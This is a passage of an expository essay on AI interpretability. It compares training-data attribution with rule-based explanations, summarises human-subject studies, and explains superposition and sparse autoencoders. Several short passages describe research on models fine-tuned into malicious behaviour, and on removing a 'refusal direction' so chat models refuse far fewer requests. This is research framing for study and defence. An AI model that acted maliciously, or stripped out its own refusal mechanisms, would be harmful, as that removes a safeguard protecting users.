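The two kinds of explanation also differ in what else they apply to. The rule works for nearby speeds as long as the model stays the same. If the programmer refits the model with a different formula, the 12 may be wrong, but there will still be no data above speed 2 until someone records a faster car. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Position* that an account of training can apply to every model a training process produces, not just to one set of parameters.

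Using the rule takes one multiplication. To get from the cases to 18, a driver must guess how distance grows with speed and apply that to a speed outside the record. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes the same burden in an experiment where people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some explanations were bar charts of LIME weights, and others showed similar people with their true incomes and the model's predictions. Participants could not improve their answers just by copying the true answers of the similar people, so they had to reason further. Rules are easier to use than examples only when they are short and use familiar quantities.

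### Changing the input or correcting the data

A driver who knows the slope can act on it, since slowing from 3 to 2.9 shortens the predicted distance by about 1.2 units. Knowing about car C doesn't help the driver decide what to do, but it may help the company that keeps the records. If a clerk recorded car C's distance wrongly, correcting the entry improves the predictions for every driver.

Changing only a model's inputs can leave the cause of a problem in place. Biderman and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that mostly produced pictures of white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before.

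Changing the data has a deeper effect but is harder to control, and a developer may know exactly which data shaped a prediction and still not know how to fix it. For example, a developer may want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in official US labour statistics. According to Biderman and colleagues, using the same proportion of women in the training pictures is not enough, and no current training method produces the desired result. Matlin and colleagues add that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture of documents are different interventions, so a developer can't use an estimate of one's effect to predict the effects of the others.

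### Access to the data and other people's records

Anyone who can run a model can fit a local rule to it, but finding the training cases usually requires the developer's help. Querying the braking model would never reveal the gap in the training data above speed 2, because the model returns a distance for every speed, whether or not any car on record travelled that fast.

Even a developer who has the data may not be free to show it. Koh and Liang's hospital model relied heavily on the records of four children when it made predictions about other children. Showing those records to a parent as an explanation would disclose other families' medical information.

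The model alone may reveal much less. Biderman and colleagues cite tests on Pythia, a family of open language models, in which attempts to detect whether a text was in the training data did barely better than guessing, partly because training used most texts only about once. An explanation that displays such a model's training texts may disclose something an outsider could hardly have found out otherwise. These results are less reassuring for a small medical model trained on the same records many times.

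A summary of the data avoids some of this exposure. In *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed explanations that describe a whole data set, including how people collected it, whom it covers and what problems it may have. For the braking model, "three cars, none faster than speed 2" would reveal the gap without disclosing any car's braking distance. But a summary would not help anyone find the clerk's mistake about car C.

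### Do the two explanations compete?

Biderman and colleagues distinguish why a model gave a certain output for a certain input from why it developed that behaviour. On this view, a rule describes how the output depends on the input, training cases describe where the behaviour came from, and the two explanations are compatible. The thousand imaginary cars support this, because they change the model's history but not its behaviour.

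Zhang and colleagues also think that different kinds of explanation complement each other. In their example, feature attribution doesn't reveal that a model relies on a sensitive feature, but examining the model's internal parts reveals neurons that encode a biased pattern. After reading about a system's training data, some of the 27 participants in a study by Anik and Bunt also wanted to know which factors the system had used, particularly when judging whether it was fair.

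Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining single outputs helps companies with quality control and legal compliance, but consider it "fundamentally limited" as science. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a stronger claim by Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote *Position*. She argued in 2023 that people can fully understand a model's internals only in light of how they developed. Someone who studies only the finished model may be wrong about what a structure does or where it came from.

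Neurons that respond to a single class of pictures are the best evidence that studying a network's training history can correct a mistaken idea about what its parts are for. These neurons looked like ideal units of explanation because each seemed to stand for one thing. Researchers then found that they harmed the network's performance, and later work identified them as leftovers from early training.

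But this doesn't show that we always need the history. The formula f(x) = 2x² fully describes how the braking model's output depends on speed, and the three cars add nothing to that description. Saphra's claim is more convincing for large networks, because nobody can read their formulas and any clue about what a part does helps.

Even if the two explanations answer different questions, a reader may have time for only one, and which one to give depends on why they are asking. A driver who asks "Why 18?" in order to stop sooner needs the slope, while one who wonders whether to believe the number should first hear that no recorded car went faster than 2.

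### Three explanations side by side

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built both levels of explanation into Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. For any passage it generates, a user can see which prompt words had the most influence, which concepts contributed, and which training passages are most similar.

The concept scores describe the model's computation. During training, the model learned to detect labelled concepts, and its score for each possible output word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts, from unlabelled ones and from a remainder. The training passages have a weaker connection to the output because they come from a search for similar representations, which Madsen and colleagues call a proxy for influence, not a causal account. So a user can see that a concept contributed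 to a passage and read similar training texts, but can't tell which texts led the model to learn the concept.

### Which data formed an internal component?

Influence functions can address that question if a researcher replaces the prediction with a score for some part of the model. This works because the formula applies to any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters.

In the braking model we could ask which cars determined the slope at speed 3, which is 6w. Deleting each car and refitting gives the exact answer:

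| Car deleted | Slope at speed 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| A | 12.35 |
| B | 11.65 |
| C | 12 |

This joins the two levels, because the driver learns both that each extra unit of speed adds about 12 units of distance and that the figure would be 12.35 without car A.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applies this idea to attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw on earlier words in a text. The paper mainly studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next. The method has four steps.

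1. Choose a head and a score g for how well it does its job. For induction heads, g measures how strongly the head promotes the right next word in random sequences that repeat.
2. Find the stretch of training in which the head forms.
3. For each training text z from that stretch, estimate the change in g if z were deleted as ∇g · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂), using only the head's own parameters. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian H.
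4. Retrain the model without the most influential texts, or with extra copies of them, and watch the head develop.

They tested the method on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most about a tenth of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen texts had little effect. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a long text rose and fell with the heads, which suggests that the heads contribute to this ability.

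Many of the influential texts would look like rubbish to a person. They included repetitive XML and LaTeX, database rows, and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". It makes sense that a model learns to continue repetitions from repetitive text, but few people would guess from the trained head that this kind of text mattered.

However, these texts seem to affect when the heads form more than whether they form. Models trained with and without them eventually reached similar scores, and in the smallest model the head kept developing even when training skipped 95% of the texts during the critical period. An earlier paper, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), likewise found that no small set of examples was critical to learning a concept. "Repetitive text" therefore explains the origin of an induction head better than a list of documents does. Chen and colleagues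 tested this explanation by having a language model write programs that generate artificial text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%.

The method misses training texts that affect a head indirectly, by changing earlier parts of the network. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head stopped behaving like an induction head after an intervention, perhaps because other heads had taken over, so a single head may be the wrong thing to trace. Chen and colleagues also ran the method on models with up to seven billion parameters, but only inspected the top texts and did not retrain those models. Even for the small models, the public checkpoints were too far apart, so the researchers had to train new copies from scratch. Someone with access only to a finished model could not use the method.

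### From components to concepts

A researcher may want to study a broad trait, such as a tendency to give malicious answers, that nobody has traced to a particular head. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) represents the trait as a direction v in the space of activations. The score for a prompt x is v · a(x), where a(x) is the list of activations for that prompt. The influence function estimates how each training text changes this score.

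They fine-tuned language models with seven and eight billion parameters on data sets of half harmless text and half harmful text, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. In every test, removing the texts with the highest scores and retraining made the model less malicious, and the method beat ordinary influence functions. For one answer about revenge, the new method pointed to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, while ordinary influence functions pointed to data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

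A faster version skips the gradients and scores each training text by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the text itself expresses the trait. Scoring 1,000 texts this way took 57 seconds instead of 1,170. On a set of real conversations, training on the safest 5% by this measure matched the full set's score for following instructions, while the score for malice was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the faster version sometimes failed completely when the harmful data consisted of mistakes in mathematics, which don't look malicious. It is a similarity search along one direction, so it works best when a training text resembles the behavior it causes. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for what would happen if the text were removed.

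*Concept-TRAK* (2025) applies a related idea to image generators. It compares the direction in which training on a picture changes the generator with the direction that makes a chosen concept more likely. In both methods, someone has to choose the concept before the search begins.

### Tracing the rule itself

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) join the levels most directly in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They fit a simple rule to a model's behaviour, then examine how each training example changes the rule's weights, much as the table above shows how each car changes the slope.

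The behaviour is refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The rule's inputs are 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into patterns that are often easier to interpret. The weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X contains the features' activations on thousands of test prompts, Y contains the log-probability that the model answers each prompt with "I can't", I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The researchers take one training step on a single example, measure the changes in X and Y, and calculate the change in W. This separates two effects the example may have. It may change how the model represents the prompts, or it may make the model more likely to refuse prompts it represents the same way.

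They did this for 200 training examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. One example taught the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also strengthened the link between descriptions of religious groups and refusal, and made questions about copyright permission less likely to lead to refusal.

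The researchers then used the method to flag examples that mainly affected the wrong features. After people reviewed the flagged examples and removed the bad ones, the retrained model responded correctly to 84% of 200 prompts, compared with 79.5% after training on all the examples. Removing examples automatically raised the score only to 80%. The original model scored 85% but refused fewer of the harmful requests. Habibi and colleagues didn't compare these results with removing examples at random, so the gain may partly reflect a smaller or differently balanced training set.

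A bigger problem is that the rule predicted whether the model would refuse with only 69.6% accuracy on the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, while always guessing the more common answer would have given 68%. The method traces changes in this rule, so it can miss an example that changes refusals in ways the 75 features don't capture.

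## Which kind of explanation helps people more

Experiments on whether rules or examples help people more have measured at least four outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on another. For example, a driver may like an explanation of the braking model but not know what the model would predict at speed 4. She may also know what it would predict but not notice that the prediction is wrong.

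| Outcome | What a participant does | With the braking model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Rates explanations or picks a favourite | Finds the slope clearer than the three cars |
| Simulation | Predicts the model's output | Answers 32 for speed 4 |
| Error detection | Judges whether an output is right | Doubts the 18 because no recorded car went that fast |
| Joint performance | Decides with the model's help | Stops in time more often than with her own judgement or the model's alone |

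Most direct comparisons date from before 2024 and used classifiers that are small by current standards. Each used a different task and display, so none replicates another.

### What people prefer

In 2020 Jeya Vikranth Jeyakumar and colleagues showed online workers several explanations for neural networks' classifications of pictures, text, sounds and sensor readings, and asked which they preferred. The workers preferred similar training examples for everything except text, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words.

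People seem to like examples less when the decision is about a person. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues studied how fair people found explanations of automated decisions, such as those about loans and insurance. One style of explanation described a similar person from the past and what had happened to them. Participants who saw several styles judged this one less fair than the others, while those who saw only one style gave about the same ratings whichever style they saw. Perhaps people only consider a similar person's record a poor reason once they know that an explanation could have listed the factors behind the decision. Their judgment is reasonable, since a loan applicant can't dispute someone else's default.

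Professionals may also want past cases to find out what worked, which is a different question from why the model gave its output. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians think aloud about complex cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while using AI tools that displayed eight kinds of information. The physicians were much more interested in the tools when these offered accurate evidence, beyond the medical literature, of what had worked for past patients. The researchers did not measure whether the physicians' decisions improved.

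### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an unusually careful comparison of rules and examples. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

In some tests, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations added and made the predictions again. In other tests, they saw an input with its output and had to predict the output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the model was wrong as often as right, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

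Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census data. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
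| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Several methods combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on census data and the prototypes' on edited inputs are clearly different from zero. The margins of error, around 9 or 10 points, are too wide to conclude that LIME suits tables and prototypes suit questions about edits. On census data, for example, LIME's gain exceeds the prototypes' by 9.6 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13. The prototypes also had the advantage of coming with scores for the features that made each one similar to the input. And they explained a network built to classify by similarity, whereas LIME and anchors explained an ordinary one.

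One test item shows how an anchor can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited sentence had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and participants had no hint from it that the output had changed to negative.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating on both data sets, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's outputs better when they rated an explanation higher.

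### Spotting the model's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants to judge whether ResNet-34, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and confidence. Some also saw a heat map from GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation, two methods that highlight the regions that count most towards the label. Others saw a map from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object and has no access to the network. A final group saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

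| Participants saw | Correct on all classes | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar photographs helped people with the full range of classes but did harm with dog breeds. When the network mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets make the error obvious, because bee-eaters lack the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern. The error is harder to spot with dogs, since three pictures of the wrong breed may look just like the dog being labeled. The harm came largely from photographs that the researchers had altered with faint noise to fool the network. On unaltered dog photographs, people shown similar ones were right 82.9% of the time, slightly more often than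 a program that simply accepted confident labels (81.1%).

GradCAM did no better than a map that ignored the network, so its users probably learned little about the network from it. The result for examples is also limited, because all participants saw three random training photographs of the predicted class before every question. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of choosing similar examples over random ones, not the benefit of seeing any examples at all.

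*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite ranking with prototypes. Its studies used 950 online workers, 50 in each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four unnamed candidate species, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the right species. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network's answer was right, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, and 33.8% with ProtoTree, which compares the picture with one prototype after another in a decision tree.

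But GradCAM did little to help people spot the network's mistakes. When the network was wrong, people with GradCAM found the right species 26.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. When asked instead which species the network had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time. People could often identify the network's answer without knowing the correct one, which is a good reason to treat simulation and error detection separately. The researchers didn't run this test on wrong predictions with the prototype networks.

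In another task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 67% of the wrong predictions with GradCAM and 54% with ProtoPNet. Prototypes therefore did somewhat better in this task, after doing worse in the other one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how such networks reach their answers. The complaint is fair, but I doubt the full display would have helped. ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, scores and weights. Even the simplified version took participants 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as GradCAM.

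### Making better decisions with a model

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports the most encouraging result for examples. Its 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, judged either people's incomes from census profiles or their professions from online biographies. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each participant decided 16 cases alone and then decided them again with the model's predictions, half with LIME and half with the two nearest training cases. The study used cases on which the model was right 62.5% of the time.

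| Task | Alone | With LIME | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants shown similar cases did better than they or the model did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. The advantage came from the cases the model got wrong. When participants had first identified a profession correctly and the model then contradicted them, they ended up with the right answer 75% of the time with similar cases and 41% with LIME. The similar cases came with their true answers, so people could see when the model had got both of them wrong. When participants had first been wrong and the model was right, LIME did better, 72% to 58%. LIME seems to have made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right.

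However, the researchers deliberately included many more errors than the models usually make. On ordinary test data, the income model was right 80.8% of the time. With similar cases, participants were right in 59 of the 65 decisions where the model was right, and in 15 of the 39 where it was wrong. At the model's usual error rate, they would be right about 81% of the time, the same as the model alone. For professions, the figure is 76%, compared with 75% for the model. With LIME, it is about 73% on both tasks. Participants would therefore still do better with similar cases than with LIME, but barely better than the model alone. The experiment also didn't test predictions without explanations, so it can't show how much either explanation added.

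About as many participants preferred LIME (11) as preferred similar cases (10). Seven of those 11 had done better with similar cases.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, reached the opposite conclusion about reliance. Their participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which type of forest covered a piece of land. Examples were worse than feature-based explanations at getting people to rely on the model when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. For forests, which few people know much about, many of the explanations had none of the benefits Wang and Yin were looking for.

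Explanations of either kind may not add much to the prediction itself. Alufaisan et al. (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that predictions usually improved people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that both rules and examples often led people to trust predictions more, including wrong ones.

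Even when explanations improve people's decisions, the improvement may have little to do with the model's reasons. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Some saw two similar texts, some saw LIME's highlights, and some saw highlights on random words. All three groups made better decisions than people without explanations. The result for random highlights makes Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system of meaningless highlights seem more plausible.

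### Do more correct attributions help people understand?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the correctness of an explanation matters, using a simulated AI whose rule the researchers had written. The AI sorted wavy lines into two classes by whether a certain short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked the stretch, but for some participants the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area was right. The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

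| Correctness of the heat map | Predictions that matched the AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a heat map that was 70% correct was already almost useless, and making it less correct changed little. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret.

Individual results were split in a way the averages don't show. With a perfectly correct heat map, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others scored near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could say what the AI was looking for. People who did badly often didn't realise it. Of those given the least correct heat maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those given perfect ones.

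So correctness was necessary in this task but not sufficient. A heat map shows where to look, but the reader still has to work out what matters there. Critics make the same complaint about examples.

### How people read attributions

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use attributions. It first had 20 students think aloud, then tested 335 online participants on predicting a model's output from five features of a wine, a patch of forest or a person. The models were small neural networks or sets of decision trees, explained with LIME or SHAP. Some participants saw bars showing how each feature counted for or against a label, others saw only how important each feature was, and a third group saw no explanation.

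People who saw bars in both directions added them up. This worked well, but LIME and SHAP scores are designed to add up to roughly the model's output, so it is close to reading the answer off the explanation. Hase and Bansal had tested people on new inputs for this reason. *CoAX* made the test harder by removing the bars. People who had trained with them still did better than people who had never had them, but only 32% to 65%, depending on the data set, went on estimating and adding contributions. The rest went back to watching a few features that had seemed to matter. People who saw only importance scores used a wider mix of strategies, and some ignored the scores.

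CoAX is also the name of the simulation that Bin Rawshan and colleagues built to imitate these strategies. At its core is a formula for how strongly a new input x reminds a person of an earlier one, x′:

S(x, x′) = e^(−αd + A), where A = −λ ln Δt

Here d is the distance between the two inputs, α sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, Δt is the time since the person saw x′, and λ is the rate of forgetting. The chance that the person chooses a label is that label's share of the total similarity. A person who can't add up bars compares the new case with remembered ones. If this is right, people who receive rules still rely partly on examples, and the choice between rules and examples is less stark than the design of most of these experiments implies.

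The evidence for the simulation is mixed. It fitted people's answers more closely than three standard machine learning models did. But on a measure that also penalises extra parameters, a small neural network did better for people with signed bars, scoring 21.3 to the simulation's 25.7 (lower is better).

*Comparables XAI* (2026) combines the two kinds of explanation by presenting a similar case along with the adjustments that lead from it to the new one. For the braking model, the explanation could start from car C, with a distance of 8 units at speed 2, and add 10 for the extra unit of speed to reach 18. The driver gets a real case and doesn't have to guess how distance grows with speed.

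### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in the examples people were shown. Sivaraman and colleagues point to an experiment on chest X-rays by Prinster and colleagues, in which highlighted regions worked better than an example. That experiment showed a single similar X-ray, whereas the experiment on incomes and professions showed two cases and whether the model had been right about them. The other studies of errors and decisions are worth checking for similar differences.

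| Study | Examples on display | Did they reveal past errors? | Compared with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* | Two nearest cases | Yes | Better |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three nearest from the predicted class | No | Better on all classes, not on dogs |
| Kim and colleagues | Prototype patches | No | Worse than GradCAM at picking the species |
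| Wang and Yin | One case from the predicted class and one from another | No, only cases the model got right | Worse |

Examples had their clearest advantage in the only display that revealed the model's errors. The same information could accompany a rule, for instance as "the model was wrong about both of the nearest cases". The result may therefore reflect the value of a track record more than the value of examples. The attributions also differed. Sivaraman and colleagues note that the X-ray display drew attention to one region, whereas the income chart gave every feature equal visual weight.

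What people already know also matters. People can use an example only if they can see the relevant difference, as they can with lorikeets but not with similar breeds of dog. If they can already do the task, an explanation may distract them. One participant who judged professions described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when shown similar cases. This suggests, though from very few people, that a visible track record can help those who know little about the subject.

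The type of data probably matters too. Words and table columns already have names, so a list of weights is easy to read, but readers have to name for themselves what a heat map marks on a photograph. This fits both Jeyakumar's finding about text and LIME's success on census data, though LIME didn't help Hase and Bansal's participants with film reviews.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A better experiment would use one model and one set of cases and measure all four outcomes separately. Some participants would work alone, and some would see only the model's prediction and confidence. Others would also get a rule, examples, or both. Other groups would get random highlights or random examples, to show how much of any benefit comes from the explanation's content. The groups with rules and with examples would receive the same information about the model's past errors. Sivaraman and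 colleagues recommend removing one piece of information at a time from the same display, which would serve the same purpose.

The model should make mistakes about as often in the study as it does in normal use, or the researchers should reweight the results to correct for the difference. They should also know how faithful each explanation is. Otherwise, if rules don't help the participants, the researchers can't tell whether rules are unhelpful in general or these particular rules were wrong.

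Baer and colleagues calculated that groups of 50 people could reliably detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 4 points, about what similar photographs added in Nguyen's experiment, would take roughly 230 people in each group.

All these experiments used systems that choose among fixed labels. A language model's answer may be a page long, so there is no single output to guess. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations made a language model's behaviour easier to predict, but it used other models as the predictors. Researchers would need to test people to learn whether explanations help them as much, or whether the training texts behind an answer would help them more.

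## How the representations in deep networks differ from human concepts

Rules and examples both explain predictions in terms people already know, such as words, census columns or photographs of birds. A deep network's internal representations consist only of activations, which can differ from human concepts in form (how the network encodes a distinction in numbers) or in content (which distinction it encodes).

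A network can represent familiar concepts in an unfamiliar form. For example, the version of the braking model that doubles the distance on a wet road could run on a small network with two units. On a dry road, both units hold the speed. On a wet road, one holds the speed plus 1 and the other holds the speed minus 1, so for a car at speed 3 they hold 4 and 2. Neither unit alone stands for speed or wetness, but half their sum is 3, which is the speed, and half their difference is 1, which means the road is wet.

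A unit could be 1 for slow cars on wet roads and fast cars on dry roads, and 0 for every other car. This code is simple, but drivers don't group cars that way, just as people outside philosophy don't sort emeralds into grue and not grue.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between how simple a representation's shape is and whether people can understand what it represents. The two are easy to confuse, because a researcher who can't interpret a unit doesn't know at first whether the difficulty comes from how the concept is encoded or from the concept itself.

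### Concepts as directions

The simplest way for a network to represent concepts is to give each one its own unit. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton described an alternative, the distributed code, in which a concept is a pattern across many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. Three on-off units can represent only three concepts if each concept has its own unit, but they can form eight patterns. Similar concepts can also have overlapping patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

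A popular hypothesis about modern networks is that many concepts correspond to directions, which are fixed proportions among the activations. In the two-unit braking network, the activations are

speed × (1, 1) + wet × (1, −1)

so speed has the direction (1, 1) and wetness has the direction (1, −1). Adding a multiple of a direction to the activations adds more of that concept. The best-known example comes from Word2Vec, a 2013 method for learning word embeddings, where the embedding of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in chat models. When they removed it from the activations, the models refused far fewer requests, and when they added it, the models refused more.

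Whether a unit looks clean depends on which concepts the observer starts from. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) illustrates this with two handmade networks that sort points on a plane. One counts as clean because each unit in its first layer detects a single property, such as being right of centre or above it. If we described the points using axes turned by 45 degrees, the other network would count as clean instead.

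A concept's direction can also change from layer to layer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tracks mathematical concepts through four language models. The cosine between a concept's directions in neighbouring layers (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular) was about 0.89, and the resemblance faded over 10 or 11 layers, so a researcher who labels directions may need new labels every few layers. But concepts that were close together in one layer stayed close in another. The correlation between the two layers' tables of similarities was 0.98 to 0.99, although using the same texts at every layer may have inflated that figure.

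### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. A network with two units can keep only two features fully separate, because at most two directions on a plane can be perpendicular to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, provided the features seldom occur together.

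Suppose a network with two units has to store snow, trumpets and bicycles. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

snow = (1, 0), trumpet = (−0.5, 0.87), bicycle = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces negative totals with 0.

| In the picture | Activations | Snow | Trumpet | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
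| Snow | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow and a trumpet | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code works perfectly when only one feature is present, but two features together each come out at half strength, and all three cancel. Few pictures contain snow, a trumpet and a bicycle together, so the network can represent the third feature with little loss of accuracy. The tradeoff is much better in a space with thousands of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

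The units are hard to interpret one at a time, even though snow, trumpets and bicycles are all ordinary concepts. The first unit is positive for snow and negative for both trumpets and bicycles, which are unrelated. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

### Sparse autoencoders depend on the size of their dictionary

By 2023 many researchers had concluded that individual neurons were the wrong place to look. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to undo superposition by rewriting a network's activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. In the usual notation,

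f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Df + c

loss = |a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here, a is the list of activations, f is the longer list of features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The columns of D are the features' directions, which together form the dictionary. W, D, b and c are the parameters. The loss is small when the reconstruction â is close to a and few features are active. λ sets the balance between these two aims.

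A dictionary with three entries is right for the picture with snow, trumpets and bicycles because we put in three features. Nobody knows the right number for a real network, so researchers have to choose one, and their choice changes which features they find. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a tiny language model with 512 neurons. A dictionary of 512 entries contained one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 entries contained three base64 features, one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode into readable text. Both lists make sense, and we can't tell from the model which one to prefer.

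In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the dictionary of another, and it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In the same year Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. A sparse autoencoder's feature may describe something in the network well, but these results make it hard to believe that the dictionary lists the network's own concepts.

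Human concepts don't usually match single entries either. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares units of human meaning with units from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One-to-one matches were rare, but several model units together could often recover a human one. Two features can also jointly represent a concept that neither suggests alone. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), one autoencoder feature responds to forms of "add" in various languages and another to verbs of arranging and sorting. The words that activate both are verbs for adding, inserting, attaching and removing. Of 37 such overlaps, seven formed a clean concept even though a language model judged that the two features had nothing in common.

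### Days of the week in a circle

A direction suits a quantity such as speed, which can grow indefinitely. It doesn't suit days of the week, because a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models arrange the days in a circle. In an ideal version, day k, counting from Monday as 0, has the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

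With the seven days of the week spaced evenly around a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees. To find the day two days after Saturday, a model can turn 103 degrees from Saturday, past Sunday to Monday. When Engels and colleagues changed the positions on the circle inside the models, the answers to such questions changed accordingly, so the models use the circle.

A 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, argues that the idea of concepts as directions depends on whether features still add up, so that a network can store the day of the week alongside other information and scale each part up or down. Whether a feature needs one dimension or two matters little. On this view, a circular feature is a modest extension of the theory. People should also find it easy to understand, because clocks arrange time in a circle too.

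### Did researchers give up on neurons too early?

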